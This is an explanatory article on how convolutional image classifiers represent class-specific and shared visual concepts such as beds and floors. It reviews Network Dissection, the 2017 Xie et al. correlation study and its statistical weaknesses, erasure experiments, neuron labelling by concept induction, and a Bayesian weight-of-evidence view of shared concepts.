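# How class-specific and shared visual concepts help or mislead convolutional networks

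## Concepts, classes and what a convolutional network computes

A convolutional neural network is a program that classifies images by passing them through layers of small learned filters. It assigns each photograph one label from a list that its designers fixed before training, such as *bedroom* from a list of 365 kinds of place. In learning to do this, it often also learns to detect things it was not trained to label, such as beds, lamps, floors and snow. These are *concepts*, meaning visual elements that a person can name and that are not themselves the label. A bed is a class-specific concept because it appears in few places other than bedrooms and hotel rooms, while a floor is a shared concept because almost every indoor class has one. The question is whether this difference determines when recognising an object helps the network classify an image correctly and when it misleads the network.

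### One bedroom, layer by layer

VGG-16, a network design from 2014, receives a photograph, such as one of a bedroom, as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels. It has 13 convolutional layers, each with a set of filters. A filter is a small grid of numbers, called weights, that slides across the picture. At every position, the network multiplies the values under the filter by the weights, adds up the products and replaces any negative total with zero. The results, arranged by position, form a feature map, which has high values wherever the picture contains the pattern that the weights match, such as a vertical edge.

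The second layer's filters slide over the first layer's feature maps instead of over pixels, and each later layer's filters slide over the maps from the layer before. The network halves the resolution every few layers. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines a copy of VGG-16 whose last convolutional layer represents the bedroom image as 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. A filter together with its feature map is called a unit.

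Units in early layers respond mostly to edges, colours and textures, and units in late layers to objects and their parts. Part of the reason is reach. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, covered small patches of many images one at a time and recorded which patches changed a unit's response. In AlexNet, a smaller network from 2012, the region that really drove a unit at the end of the convolutional layers was about 72 pixels across, enough for a lamp or the end of a bed. (The wiring would allow 195.)

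The network still has to turn feature maps into a label. The simplest way to do it appears in Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. Write $f_k(x,y)$ for the response of unit $k$ at position $(x,y)$. The network first collapses each map into one number,

$$F_k = \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y),$$

and a final linear layer then gives every class $c$ a score, its logit:

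$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k.$$

The weight $w_k^c$ is how much unit $k$ counts for or against class $c$. Finally, the softmax turns the logits $S_c$ into probabilities, $P_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_{c'} e^{S_{c'}}$, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability.

An invented network with two units and three classes can show the arithmetic. Suppose the bed unit's total for our bedroom image is 4 and the floor unit's total is 3.

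| Class | From the bed unit | From the floor unit | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bedroom | 4 × 1.0 = 4.0 | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 | 4.6 | 62% |
| hotel room | 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 | 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 | 4.1 | 38% |
| kitchen | 4 × (−0.5) = −2.0 | 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 | −1.1 | 0.2% |

The bed unit nearly rules out *kitchen* but does much less to separate *bedroom* from *hotel room*. The floor unit raises all three logits, but it slightly lowers the probability of *bedroom*, the correct class, because it adds more to *hotel room* than to *bedroom*. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a unit that added the same amount to every class would have no effect on the probabilities. Setting the floor unit to zero (ablation) raises the probability of *bedroom* from 62% to 69%.

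Real networks of the period are less transparent than this. AlexNet and VGG-16 have three fully connected layers after the convolutional ones, so no single weight connects a convolutional unit to a class, and the effect of one unit depends on the others. In their 2015 paper, Zhou and colleagues removed those layers to get the simple form above, which raised the ImageNet error rate from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet. For the unmodified networks, the practical way to find out how a unit affects a class is to change the unit and run the network again.

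### Three collections of photographs

Our bedroom example is scene classification, where the label names a kind of place rather than an object in it. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues built the standard training set, Places365 (*Places*, 2016), by searching the web for scene names and paying crowd workers to confirm or reject each image. It has 1,803,460 training photographs in 365 classes, each with one scene label and no object labels. VGG-16 ranked the correct class first for 55.2% of the validation images and in its top five for 84.9%.

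Some of the remaining errors are arguable. There is no sharp boundary between a field and a forest, and the workers confused 53 pairs of classes, such as pond and lake, often enough to need another round of labelling. For one photograph labelled *aquarium*, VGG-16 answered *restaurant*, then *ice cream parlor* and *coffee shop*. Zhou and colleagues comment that such answers are often not really wrong. Any study of why recognised objects go with mistakes therefore has to allow for some mistakes being due to the labels.

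Researchers use the ADE20K dataset to find out which objects are in a scene. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016) describe it in *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*. It has 20,210 training and 2,000 validation images, each with a scene label and an outline around every object, including the walls and floor. The average image contains 10.5 kinds of object, out of 2,693 in the whole set. A few kinds are very common, but most are rare. One expert annotated all the images, so the naming is fairly consistent. When the same person redid 61 images six months later, 82.4% of the pixels got the same label as before.

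ImageNet's labels name objects. Its usual form is the set used in the yearly competition, with 1,000 classes and over a million training images, each with one label, as described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The selection of classes is odd, with 118 dog breeds by the count in the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 15% to 21% of the validation images show objects of several classes. One image labeled *computer mouse* also contains objects from at least 11 other classes, including a keyboard, a monitor and a desk. The line between concept and label is therefore less clear in ImageNet than in Places365, since a desk can be context in an image of a mouse and the correct label for another image.

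### Matching a unit to a concept

The usual method for determining whether a unit detects a concept, such as beds, comes from Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*. They ran a large set of images with outlined concepts through a network and recorded one unit's responses at every position. They kept only the strongest 0.5% of those responses and scaled the map up to the size of the image, which gave a highlighted region for each image. They then compared these regions with the outlines of each concept. The score is intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels across all images that are in both the highlighted region and the concept, divided by the number in either.

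Suppose the beds in a test set cover 10,000 pixels, the unit's highlighted regions cover 6,000, and 4,000 of those lie on beds. The union is 10,000 + 6,000 − 4,000 = 12,000 pixels, so the IoU is 4,000 / 12,000, or 0.33, which would make the unit an excellent bed detector. Bau and colleagues used a much lower threshold, counting a unit as a detector if its best IoU exceeded 0.04. A unit that highlights 3,000 pixels, only 500 of them on beds, has an IoU of 500 / 12,500, or exactly 0.04, even though five-sixths of its highlighted area lies on something else.

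Arithmetic partly justifies the low threshold. In the 2020 version of the method, Bau and colleagues highlighted the top 1% of responses. For a concept that fills a quarter of all pixels, the best possible IoU is then 0.01 / 0.25, again 0.04, even if every highlighted pixel falls on the concept. A modest score for something as large as a wall may therefore be close to the highest possible. This matters when comparing shared concepts, many of which are large surfaces, with smaller class-specific objects.

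There are other reasons to treat the labels as approximate. A unit that responds consistently to something missing from the list of concepts still gets a poor score. In 2017, human raters found 71% of the automatic labels for AlexNet's last convolutional layer descriptive, compared with 91% of labels written by people, counting only units whose meaning people could agree on. The 2020 version replaces hand-drawn outlines with those of a second network, whose mean IoU on objects is 23.4%.

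Object detectors emerge in networks trained without object labels. In the last convolutional layer of the VGG-16 scene network, Bau and colleagues found units that match 51 kinds of object. Unit 150 matches airplanes, with an IoU of 9.0%. The network's training set, Places365, has classes for airfields, hangars and runways but no *airplane* label, and many photographs in those classes show no airplane. As an independent check, they applied the unit to ImageNet, where thresholding its response separated airliners and warplanes from everything else with 85.6% balanced accuracy (chance is 50%).

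Training on scenes seems to favour detectors for objects that distinguish scene classes over detectors for objects that are merely common. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues counted the units devoted to each object in one layer of a scene-trained AlexNet. This count had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object occurs in scene photographs, and 0.84 with the number of scene classes for which it is the single most informative object. The network may also use other cues, since 115 of the 256 units in that layer detected no object.

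### Two frequencies

A concept can be called common because it occurs in many classes or because it has a high within-class frequency, meaning that it appears in a large share of a single class's images. *Relating Input Concepts to Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (Xie, Sarker and colleagues, 2017) calculates both the number of classes and the within-class frequency, using 50 ADE20K images from each of 16 scene classes.

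Floor was common both across classes and within a class, occurring in 12 of the 16 classes and in at least 45 of the 50 airport terminal images. A bed appears in few kinds of scene but in nearly every bedroom. A rare object is of little use even if it is specific to one class. Shops occurred in only one of the 50 terminal images, so although they should be a good clue to an airport terminal, they can't help the network classify the other 49, and it has few chances to learn the connection.

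The first count is crude, because a single photograph with a floor in it is enough for a class to count as containing floors. Likewise, an object that appears only once in the whole sample counts as perfectly class-specific. Of the 370 concepts in the sample, 210 occurred in only one class, and Xie and colleagues note that many of these are probably rare within it. The count also doesn't show whether a shared concept is equally frequent in the classes that share it.

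How specific a concept is also depends on the list of classes. Among those 16 scenes, a bed separates bedrooms and hotel rooms from streets and kitchens. If the only classes were *bedroom* and *hotel room*, the bed would be a shared concept and nearly useless for telling them apart.

### Representing, correlating, causing

A sentence like "the network uses the bed" can stand for any of three claims of different strength. The weakest is that the network represents beds, meaning that something inside it responds to them. IoU matching can support this claim, as can a test like the one with the airplanes, but neither shows that the response affects the label. An experiment in *Network Dissection* shows that concept matches can change while predictions stay the same. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a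 mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Yet the rotation loses no information, and a network that undoes it in the next step makes exactly the same predictions as before. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) similarly objects that IoU matching does not show whether removing a unit would affect what the network does. It adds that even in ResNet, a deeper design, only a small fraction of units score above 4% with any concept.

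A stronger claim is that recognising a concept correlates with accuracy. To support it, researchers must measure how well the network recognises the concept and compare that measure with the network's right and wrong answers, across classes or images. Xie and colleagues made such a comparison in their 2017 study and reported that strong recognition of concepts confined to few scenes went with correct decisions, while strong recognition of widespread concepts went with errors. Such a correlation may have other causes. For example, skyscrapers look much alike from one photograph to the next, which could make them easy to classify and also make their few typical objects easy to recognise, even if neither causes the other.

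Showing that a concept changes the network's decision requires an intervention. Researchers can ablate a unit and measure the accuracy for each class again, as Bau and colleagues did in 2020, or they can alter the photograph. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues removed objects one at a time from correctly classified scenes, always choosing the object whose removal lowered the correct class's score least, until the network misclassified the scene. The bed remained in 87% of the bedrooms and the wall in 28%.

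Neither intervention isolates a single concept. Ablating a "bed unit" shows that the network relies on that unit, which may also respond to many things besides beds. Cutting the bed out of a picture shows that those pixels matter, but it also removes the bedspread's texture and leaves a scene unlike anything in the training set. I would give the most weight to a result that both methods support.

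 A result that both methods support deserves the most weight.

Much of the evidence on all three claims comes from networks designed or tested between 2012 and 2020, chiefly AlexNet, VGG and ResNet. On Places365 in 2016, these networks' top prediction was wrong for nearly half of the images, and classifiers this inaccurate may rely on floors and walls in ways that better ones do not. Many later image classifiers use no sliding filters, or learn from captions instead of a fixed list of classes. Any finding about concepts should therefore be reported with its date and network, and applied to newer systems only after someone has repeated it on them.

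## Correlation across scene classes: the 2017 study and a later comparison

Xie and colleagues claimed in a 2017 paper that class-specific objects are associated with correct answers and shared objects with wrong ones. For each of 16 kinds of scene, they measured how closely a network's feature maps matched the objects in the photographs, and compared this with how often the network named the scene correctly. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison, so the strength of the claim depends heavily on their method.

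### Scoring how well a network recognises an object

Xie and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on Places365 and trained it further (fine-tuned it) on the 16 ADE20K scene classes with at least 99 photographs each. They used a random 60% of each class for training and the other 40% for testing. After 30 passes through the training images, the network classified 74.9% of the test images correctly. That is well above VGG-16's accuracy on Places365, but telling 16 classes apart is much easier than telling 365 apart.

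The concepts of the study are the 370 kinds of object annotated in their random sample of 50 photographs per class.

Bau and colleagues had looked for single units that match a concept. Xie and colleagues thought a network might spread a concept over several units, so that one responds to the frame of a bed and another to the bedspread. They therefore scored groups of the 256 feature maps in AlexNet's last convolutional layer.

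A map in that layer is too coarse to compare with the outline of an object, so they first traced each map back to the pixels by deconvolution, which in effect runs the network backwards. According to the survey *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018), deconvolution uses a reversed counterpart of every layer. Unpooling layers restore the resolution, rectification layers remove negative values, and transposed copies of the original filters spread each value over the region it came from. The output is the same size as the photograph, and its active pixels are supposed to show what the map responded to.

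For each concept in each photograph, an algorithm then assembled the group of maps that fits the concept's outline best:

1. It starts with an empty group and a score of zero.
2. It tries adding each remaining map to the group. For each candidate, it sums the deconvolutions and compares the active pixels with the outline.
3. It keeps the map that gives the highest score, provided that the score rises by more than 0.01.
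4. It repeats the last two steps until no map raises the score by that much.

The score is the IoU of the active pixels and the concept's outline, calculated for each photograph separately instead of over all images together.

Suppose a bed covers 1,000 pixels. The best single map activates 600 of them and 300 elsewhere, for a score of 600 / 1,300, or 0.46. Another map adds 250 pixels on the bed and 50 elsewhere, which raises the score to 850 / 1,350, or 0.63, so the algorithm keeps the map. If the best remaining map would add 50 pixels on the bed and 100 elsewhere, the score would fall to 900 / 1,450, or 0.62, so the search ends.

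In one real bedroom photograph, the bed scored 0.802, a chair 0.287 and stairs 0.225. The chair's maps covered most of the chair but also picked up straight lines in the wall and floor behind it. Over all concepts and photographs, the mean score was 0.315 and the median 0.284, and a quarter of the scores were above 0.429.

### Uniqueness and popularity

Xie and colleagues measured how class-specific a concept is with a uniqueness score:

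$$U(c) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of scene classes in which } c \text{ appears}}{\text{number of scene classes}}.$$

With 16 classes, each value of $U$ corresponds to the number of scenes in which a concept appears. Wall has the lowest value, 0.063, because walls appear in 15 of the 16 scenes. Floor appears in 12 scenes and has a value of 0.25, while door, plant, window, ceiling and picture each appear in 11 and have a value of 0.3125. The 210 concepts that appear in only one scene have the highest value, 0.9375. Three quarters of all the concepts appear in at most three scenes.

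The paper's popularity score, $P(c)$, is a concept's frequency in the 50 images sampled from a scene class. A concept can therefore have a different popularity in every class, but it has only one uniqueness score.

### From all concepts to shared ones

Xie and colleagues first averaged the recognition scores of all concepts in each scene's images, without separating class-specific concepts from shared ones. They then correlated these averages with the network's accuracy on each of the 16 scenes. A correlation of 1 would mean that the 16 points lie on a rising line, and 0 that there is no linear relationship. The correlation was 0.187, so the network's general ability to recognise objects in a scene was a poor guide to how accurately it classified that scene.

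Xie and colleagues went further because of cases like the airport terminal, which the network classified poorly even though its average recognition score for the contents was high. Floors scored 0.585 and ceilings 0.559, both well within the top quarter of all scores, and nearly every terminal image contained them, but they could belong to any indoor scene. Armchairs (0.555) and shops (0.548) scored nearly as high, and Xie and colleagues regard them as better signs of a terminal, but both were very rare in the terminal images.

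Skyscraper scenes and snowy mountains were the two best-classified classes. In snowy mountain scenes, the mountain scored 0.562. In skyscraper scenes, Xie and colleagues report 0.532 for the sky, 0.407 for the skyscraper and 0.362 for buildings. The skyscraper scored well below the floor in airport terminal scenes, which fits the idea that the kind of object matters more than how well the network recognises it. The terminal is a less clear case than it looks, though, because an armchair is a doubtful sign of an airport when the other classes include living rooms and hotel rooms.

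The terminal's shops led to an analysis of rare concepts. In every scene, most concepts occurred in fewer than 10 of the 50 images. For each scene, Xie and colleagues plotted the number of images containing each concept against the concept's average recognition score, and fitted a line. With a slope of 40, for example, a concept that scores 0.7 would occur in 20 more images than one that scores 0.2. A steep line means that the well-recognised concepts tend to be the frequent ones. The slopes correlated with accuracy at 0.444, so the network tended to do better on scenes where it recognised frequent concepts well.

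For the main test, they dropped concepts with a popularity below a threshold β and split the rest at a uniqueness threshold α. They call the concepts above α "unique" and the others "misleading", though whether they mislead is the thing to be tested. Then they averaged the recognition scores of each group within each scene, and combined the two averages into one number:

$$S_{\text{syn}} = \frac{S_{\text{unique}} + 1 - S_{\text{mislead}}}{2}.$$

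This measure is high when the network recognises class-specific concepts well and shared ones badly. Its correlation with accuracy was strongest, at 0.521, when α was 0.55 and β was 0.4. At those thresholds, class-specific concepts alone correlated with accuracy at 0.454 (p = 0.078) and shared concepts alone at −0.528 (p = 0.036).

A concept passed the popularity threshold if it appeared in at least 21 of a scene's 50 images. It then counted as "unique" if it appeared in up to seven of the 16 scenes, and as "misleading" if it appeared in eight or more. An object found in seven scenes is not class-specific in any ordinary sense, so the result is better described as a contrast between objects that occur in fewer than half of the scenes and those that occur in at least half.

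The combined score correlated with accuracy slightly less strongly (0.521) than the shared concepts alone (−0.528), so adding the class-specific concepts didn't improve the prediction of accuracy.

### How much 16 points can show

Several groups have published the doubts about deconvolution discussed below. The other objections follow from the numbers in the paper and are not from the literature.

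Each correlation rests on 16 points, one per scene. The standard way to get a confidence interval for a correlation $r$ is Fisher's transformation, $z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. With 16 points this is 0.277. For the shared concepts, $z$ is −0.587, the 95% interval runs from −1.131 to −0.044, and converting back gives correlations from −0.81 to −0.04. The same calculation for the other results gives this:

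| Compared with accuracy on each scene | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of all concepts | 0.187 | −0.34 to 0.62 |
| Slope in the rare-concept analysis | 0.444 | −0.07 to 0.77 |
| Recognition of class-specific concepts | 0.454 | −0.05 to 0.78 |
| Recognition of shared concepts | −0.528 | −0.81 to −0.04 |
| Combined score | 0.521 | 0.03 to 0.81 |

So the data are consistent with anything from almost no relationship between shared concepts and errors to a strong one. For class-specific concepts, the relationship could be positive or negative.

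The intervals are also too favourable, because Xie and colleagues chose the thresholds after seeing the results. They varied α and β from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, giving 441 settings, and reported the setting at which the combined score correlated best with accuracy. A p-value of 0.036 has its usual meaning only for a single test chosen in advance. The settings overlap heavily, so they amount to far fewer than 441 separate tests. But even with only ten separate tests, chance alone would produce at least one combined correlation of 0.521 or more about 18% of the time. A fair test would be to shuffle the 16 accuracies among the scenes many times, repeat the entire search each time, and count how often the best correlation reaches 0.521. The paper reports no such test.

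The pattern appears across a range of settings. The correlation for class-specific concepts was positive over most of the grid, and the correlation for shared concepts was moderately negative for most popularity thresholds when α was below 0.7. But all the settings use the same 16 accuracies and many of the same objects, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same result on a second set of scenes would be.

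Some of the accuracies are imprecise because they come from few test images. Of the 99 game room photographs, about 40 were left for testing, so if the true accuracy were 75%, the measured accuracy would typically be off by about 7 percentage points. For streets, with about 815 test images, it would be off by 1.5 points. The correlation weights both scenes equally. In four scenes (game room, airport terminal, corridor and office), fewer than 50 images were left for testing, so some of the 50 sampled photographs must have been in the network's training set.

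### Other reasons why scenes differ

Even a firm correlation across scenes would not show that recognising a floor leads to mistakes. Suppose the network misclassified 20 of the 50 terminals, and that floors scored 0.585 on average both in those 20 and in the other 30. The floor score would then not explain which terminals the network got wrong, but the terminal class, with its high floor score and low accuracy, would still contribute to the negative correlation. Xie and colleagues averaged over each class, so they couldn't distinguish this case from one in which the misclassified images have higher floor scores. They write in the abstract that concept recognition "impacts decision making", which is more than the design can establish. Their conclusion is more careful, and they planned to look at individual misclassifications and to cover up objects in later work.

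Scenes also differ in ways that could produce the correlation by themselves. Eleven of the 16 are indoors, and several of these, such as bedroom, hotel room and living room, look alike. Xie and colleagues attribute the lowest uniqueness scores, those of walls, floors and doors, to the number of indoor scenes, but they don't test indoor and outdoor scenes separately. If outdoor scenes were easier to classify and had lower recognition scores for shared concepts, each by two within-group standard deviations, the correlation over all 16 scenes would be about −0.46 even with no relationship among the indoor scenes or among the outdoor ones. It is also unclear what score the analysis assigns to a scene with no shared concept above the popularity threshold, which may well be true of snowy mountains.

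The amount of training data also varies, from 99 photographs (game room) to 2,038 (street), so after the 60% split the network trained on roughly 59 game rooms and 1,223 streets. Networks tend to favour classes with more training examples, and airport terminals, with 107 photographs, are among the smallest classes. Class size can't be the entire explanation, because snowy mountains have only 132 photographs and are among the best-classified scenes.

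Some objects nearly coincide with the scene label. A skyscraper is the most prominent object in skyscraper scenes, and the class name *mountain snowy* includes the word "mountain". Recognising these objects is almost the same as classifying the scene, so a positive correlation between the two is partly true by definition. A cleaner test would leave out any object that the label names.

### What the recognition score measures

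The overlap score favours large objects. A deconvolution that was active over the whole of every photograph would score 0.30 on a floor that fills 30% of the picture, but only 0.01 on a lamp that fills 1%. The study's median score was slightly below 0.30. Network Dissection counts only a unit's strongest responses, so it favours small objects.

Many shared concepts are large surfaces, so a high score for them may partly reflect how much bare floor and wall the photographs show. Such scenes could be hard to classify simply because they contain little else to identify them. But size can't explain all of the scores, because floor and ceiling both scored above 0.55 in airport terminals, and they can't both fill more than half of the same picture.

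Another difficulty is that the algorithm uses the outline to choose the maps, and makes a new choice for every photograph. With 256 maps to pick from, it can often find some combination that fits, even if no fixed group of units responds to floors in general. A simple test would be to choose one group using half of the photographs and score it on the other half.

Xie and colleagues use three photographs of cats to illustrate why they study groups of feature maps rather than single ones. The deconvolution of one map showed the cat's face or fur in the first photograph, something unrelated to the cat in the second, and something unclear in the third. They conclude that single maps do not represent concepts consistently, but the example could equally mean that deconvolution is an unreliable guide to what a map represents.

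Other researchers have reached that view in different ways. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) shows that deconvolution is equivalent to backpropagation, which calculates how sensitive an output is to each pixel, except at the steps where the network replaces negative values with zero. There, backpropagation lets the returning signal through wherever the original input was positive, while deconvolution lets it through wherever the signal itself is positive. Deconvolution's result is therefore not a true sensitivity. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) tests a network made only of convolutional layers and finds that deconvolution produces no sharp or recognisable images for the higher layers.

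Mahendran and Vedaldi applied deconvolution to the last layer of AlexNet, the network that Xie and colleagues used. The deconvolutions reproduced the photograph's edges and shapes accurately but showed poorly where the unit's evidence was. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) offers a reason, arguing from theory that deconvolution essentially recovers part of the input image and that this recovery is unrelated to the network's decision.

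This is a serious problem for the recognition score. If a deconvolution traces the edges of whatever is in the photograph, it will fit the outline of an object with clear edges whether or not the network uses the object. The negative correlation might also appear with a better method, but somebody would have to compute it again, for example with the highlighted regions of Network Dissection.

### Erasing concepts in 99 ImageNet classes

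Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2019) provide better evidence on part of the claim. In *Recurrent Feedback Improves Feedforward Representations in Deep Neural Networks*, they studied why adding feedback connections to VGG16 made it more robust to noise. As part of that work, they measured which visual patterns the network needs to recognise 99 randomly selected ImageNet classes.

Yan and colleagues derived their concepts from the network's features rather than from human annotation. At every position of a feature layer, the network produces a list of numbers, one per filter. They collected these lists for all images of a class, at the end of the third of VGG16's five stages, and grouped similar lists into clusters. Each cluster is a "visual concept". For faces, the clusters correspond to things like eyes and lips, but a person may not be able to name every one.

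To find out how important a concept is, they erased it inside the network. At a position that belongs to the concept, they set the layer's values to zero and weakened the values around it, in a square of 5 by 5 cells, with the effect fading towards the edge. They ran the remaining layers on the altered values and recorded the new probability of the correct class. If a concept occurred at several positions, they erased one at a time and averaged the results. The importance of concept $k$ is then

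$$S_k = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{i \in M_k,\; P_i > 0.3} \frac{P_i - P_i^{\text{erased}}}{P_i},$$

where $M$ is the set of images of the class, $M_k$ the images that contain the concept, and $P_i$ the probability that the network originally gave the correct class for image $i$. The condition $P_i > 0.3$ leaves out images that the network classified badly to begin with.

A few concepts in each class mattered far more than the rest. A concept's importance rose with its frequency within the class and fell with the number of similar concepts in other classes. The paper shows both relationships in scatter plots but gives no coefficients in the text, so their strength is hard to judge.

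Part of the frequency result follows from the formula, which, as printed, sums over the images that contain the concept but divides by the number of all images in the class. In a class with 100 well-classified images, a concept that occurs in 80 of them and lowers the probability by 10% each time has an importance of 0.08. One that occurs in 20 and lowers it by 30% has an importance of only 0.06, although its effect is three times as large wherever it occurs. Frequent concepts would therefore tend to come out as important even if every concept had the same effect when present. Yan and colleagues don't discuss this. The formula does not build in the result about similar concepts in other classes in the same way, so that result is more informative.

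Yan and colleagues found that a concept contributed less to the correct answer if it resembled many concepts in other classes, as one would expect if it does little to tell the classes apart. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between recognition and accuracy, because they changed the network's internal values and measured the effect on its answer. They used a different network, with objects instead of scenes as classes, and did not use deconvolution to find the concepts.

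A concept that contributes less does not necessarily mislead the network. If it did, erasing it would raise the probability of the correct class, making its importance negative, and Yan and colleagues don't report whether this happened. They also included only images to which the network gave the correct class a probability above 0.3. Their results therefore support the idea that class-specific concepts are more useful, but don't show whether shared concepts cause mistakes. Erasing one position at a time also understates the importance of anything that occurs twice, such as eyes.

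### Naming hidden neurons

Sarker and Hitzler, who wrote the 2017 paper with three others, later turned to a different problem, naming what a neuron responds to. Their first paper on it was *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (2023). *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) is a fuller study. It again used ADE20K, but with ten scene classes, a newer network (ResNet50V2, with 86.5% validation accuracy) and no deconvolution. It examined the 64 neurons of the layer just before the output, each of which produces a single number per image instead of a map.

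For each neuron, they separated the images that activate it to at least 80% of its maximum from those that activate it to at most 20%. A logic program then searched a hierarchy of about two million Wikipedia categories for a description that fits the objects in the first set of images but not those in the second. For one neuron, the program returned "crosswalk". They tested this label on new pictures from Google Images. The neuron was activated by 88.7% of the crosswalk pictures, compared with 28.9% of pictures found with other labels. In all, 19 different labels passed both this check and a statistical test.

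A neuron with a label like this can also respond to many pictures without the named object. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) examines how often this happens. A neuron labelled "building" responded to 89% of building pictures but also to 72% of the others. Groups of neurons were more selective. A neuron labelled "skyscraper" responded to 99% of skyscraper pictures and 55% of the others, while three skyscraper neurons were active together for 95% of skyscraper pictures and 29% of the others. This supports the assumption behind the 2017 recognition score that a network can spread a concept over several units.

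Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the labelling with another network, InceptionV3, on ten classes from the scene collection SUN2012. Of 64 neurons, 32 responded to at least 80% of the pictures for their label, and 29 of these also passed the statistical test. The three that failed were labelled "cars", "plant" and "field". Many of the successful labels are for class-specific objects, such as toilets, beds and dishwashers, and six neurons were labelled "snowy mountain", one of the ten classes.

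Wall, floor and ceiling are missing from the confirmed labels, but the method could hardly have found them, so their absence doesn't show that the network ignores shared concepts. The method ranks labels by coverage, the share of images that a label sorts correctly into strongly and weakly activating ones. An object that is in nearly every photograph can't get a high coverage, even if the neuron responds to it. Suppose 50 images activate a neuron strongly and 950 weakly. If walls appear in all 50 and in 900 of the others, "wall" sorts only 50 + 50 of the 1,000 images correctly, a coverage of 10%. If crosswalks appear in 40 of the 50 and in 10 of the others, "crosswalk" sorts 40 + 940 correctly, a coverage of 98%.

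None of these papers re-examines the relationship between recognition and accuracy. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026), a study of farm photographs, comes closest. Earlier work had shown that some networks can classify crops and weeds from a 20-by-20-pixel patch, usually taken from the background. The 2026 study tested whether simple visual properties of these patches, such as edges and textures, predict the activity of individual neurons. If a network relies on the background, one might expect more of its neurons to clearly match one of these properties.

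The results did not follow that pattern. On photographs of cassava leaves, the networks classified patches 13.6 percentage points better than chance, and 19% of the tested matches between a neuron and a property held up. On sugarcane, the networks were only 7.8 points better than chance, but 41% of the matches held up. On a collection of flowers, the patches were almost useless for classification, yet about 28% held up. Five datasets are too few to establish a rule, and results for textures may not apply to objects. Still, the comparison does not support the assumption that a network relies most on the things its neurons most recognisably respond to. The 2017 correlations can explain the network's mistakes only if something like that assumption is true.

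## What probability theory predicts about shared concepts

A concept that is equally common in every class carries no information about the class. If a wall is visible in 95% of kitchens and 95% of dining rooms, seeing one doesn't change the odds between the two, and an ideal classifier would ignore it. Recognizing walls and floors should therefore neither help nor harm classification. Yet in the 2017 study by Xie and colleagues, good recognition of such concepts was associated with errors.

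If that correlation is real, it has two obvious explanations, which lead to different kinds of mistake. The shared concepts may not be equally common in the classes that share them, or the network may handle them worse than an ideal classifier would.

### How strongly an object favours a class

Suppose a photograph shows either a kitchen ($K$) or a dining room ($D$), and let $e$ be the fact that a certain object is visible in it. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a kitchen as $P(K \mid e) = P(e \mid K)\,P(K) / P(e)$, and likewise for a dining room. Dividing one by the other removes $P(e)$, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

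$$\log \frac{P(K \mid e)}{P(D \mid e)} = \log \frac{P(K)}{P(D)} + \log \frac{P(e \mid K)}{P(e \mid D)}.$$

The left side is the log odds after seeing the object. The first term on the right is the log odds before seeing it, which depends only on how common the two classes are. The last term is the log-likelihood ratio, which depends only on how often the object appears in each class.

Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, call this last term the weight of evidence and trace it to the philosopher Peirce in 1878. In their example, a fever is twice as likely in a patient with flu as in one without, so it doubles the odds of flu. Flu may still be unlikely, because the odds may have been tiny to begin with.

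Here are some invented frequencies for the two rooms, with natural logarithms:

| Object | Share of kitchens | Share of dining rooms | Likelihood ratio | Log ratio (positive for kitchen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wall | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
| stove | 0.80 | 0.02 | 40 for kitchen | 3.69 |
| table | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.8 for dining room | −0.59 |
| chair | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.8 for dining room | −0.59 |
| plate | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.8 for dining room | −0.59 |

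If both rooms are equally common, a stove alone makes a kitchen 98% likely (40 / 41), and a plate alone makes a dining room 64% likely (1.8 / 2.8). The wall and the plate are both shared concepts, found in both classes, and the 2017 uniqueness score would treat them alike. But unlike the wall, which never favours the wrong class, the plate does so in half of all kitchens.

Like class specificity, the ratio depends on which classes are compared. If 5% of beach photographs show a wall, a wall favours a kitchen over a beach by 19 to 1. When there are many classes, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest explaining a prediction in steps, each ruling out some of the remaining classes. A wall would help in an early step that separates indoor from outdoor scenes, but not in the last step, which separates kitchens from dining rooms.

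### Cue validity, an earlier version of the idea

Psychologists have a similar measure called *cue validity*. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, describe the cue validity of an attribute as its frequency in one category divided by its total frequency in all the relevant categories. For the stove and kitchens this is 0.80 / 0.82, or 0.98, and for the wall it is 0.5. When the classes are equally large, cue validity is the probability of the class given the object. It falls as more classes share the object, so a wall that was equally common in ten classes would have a cue validity of 0.1 for each.

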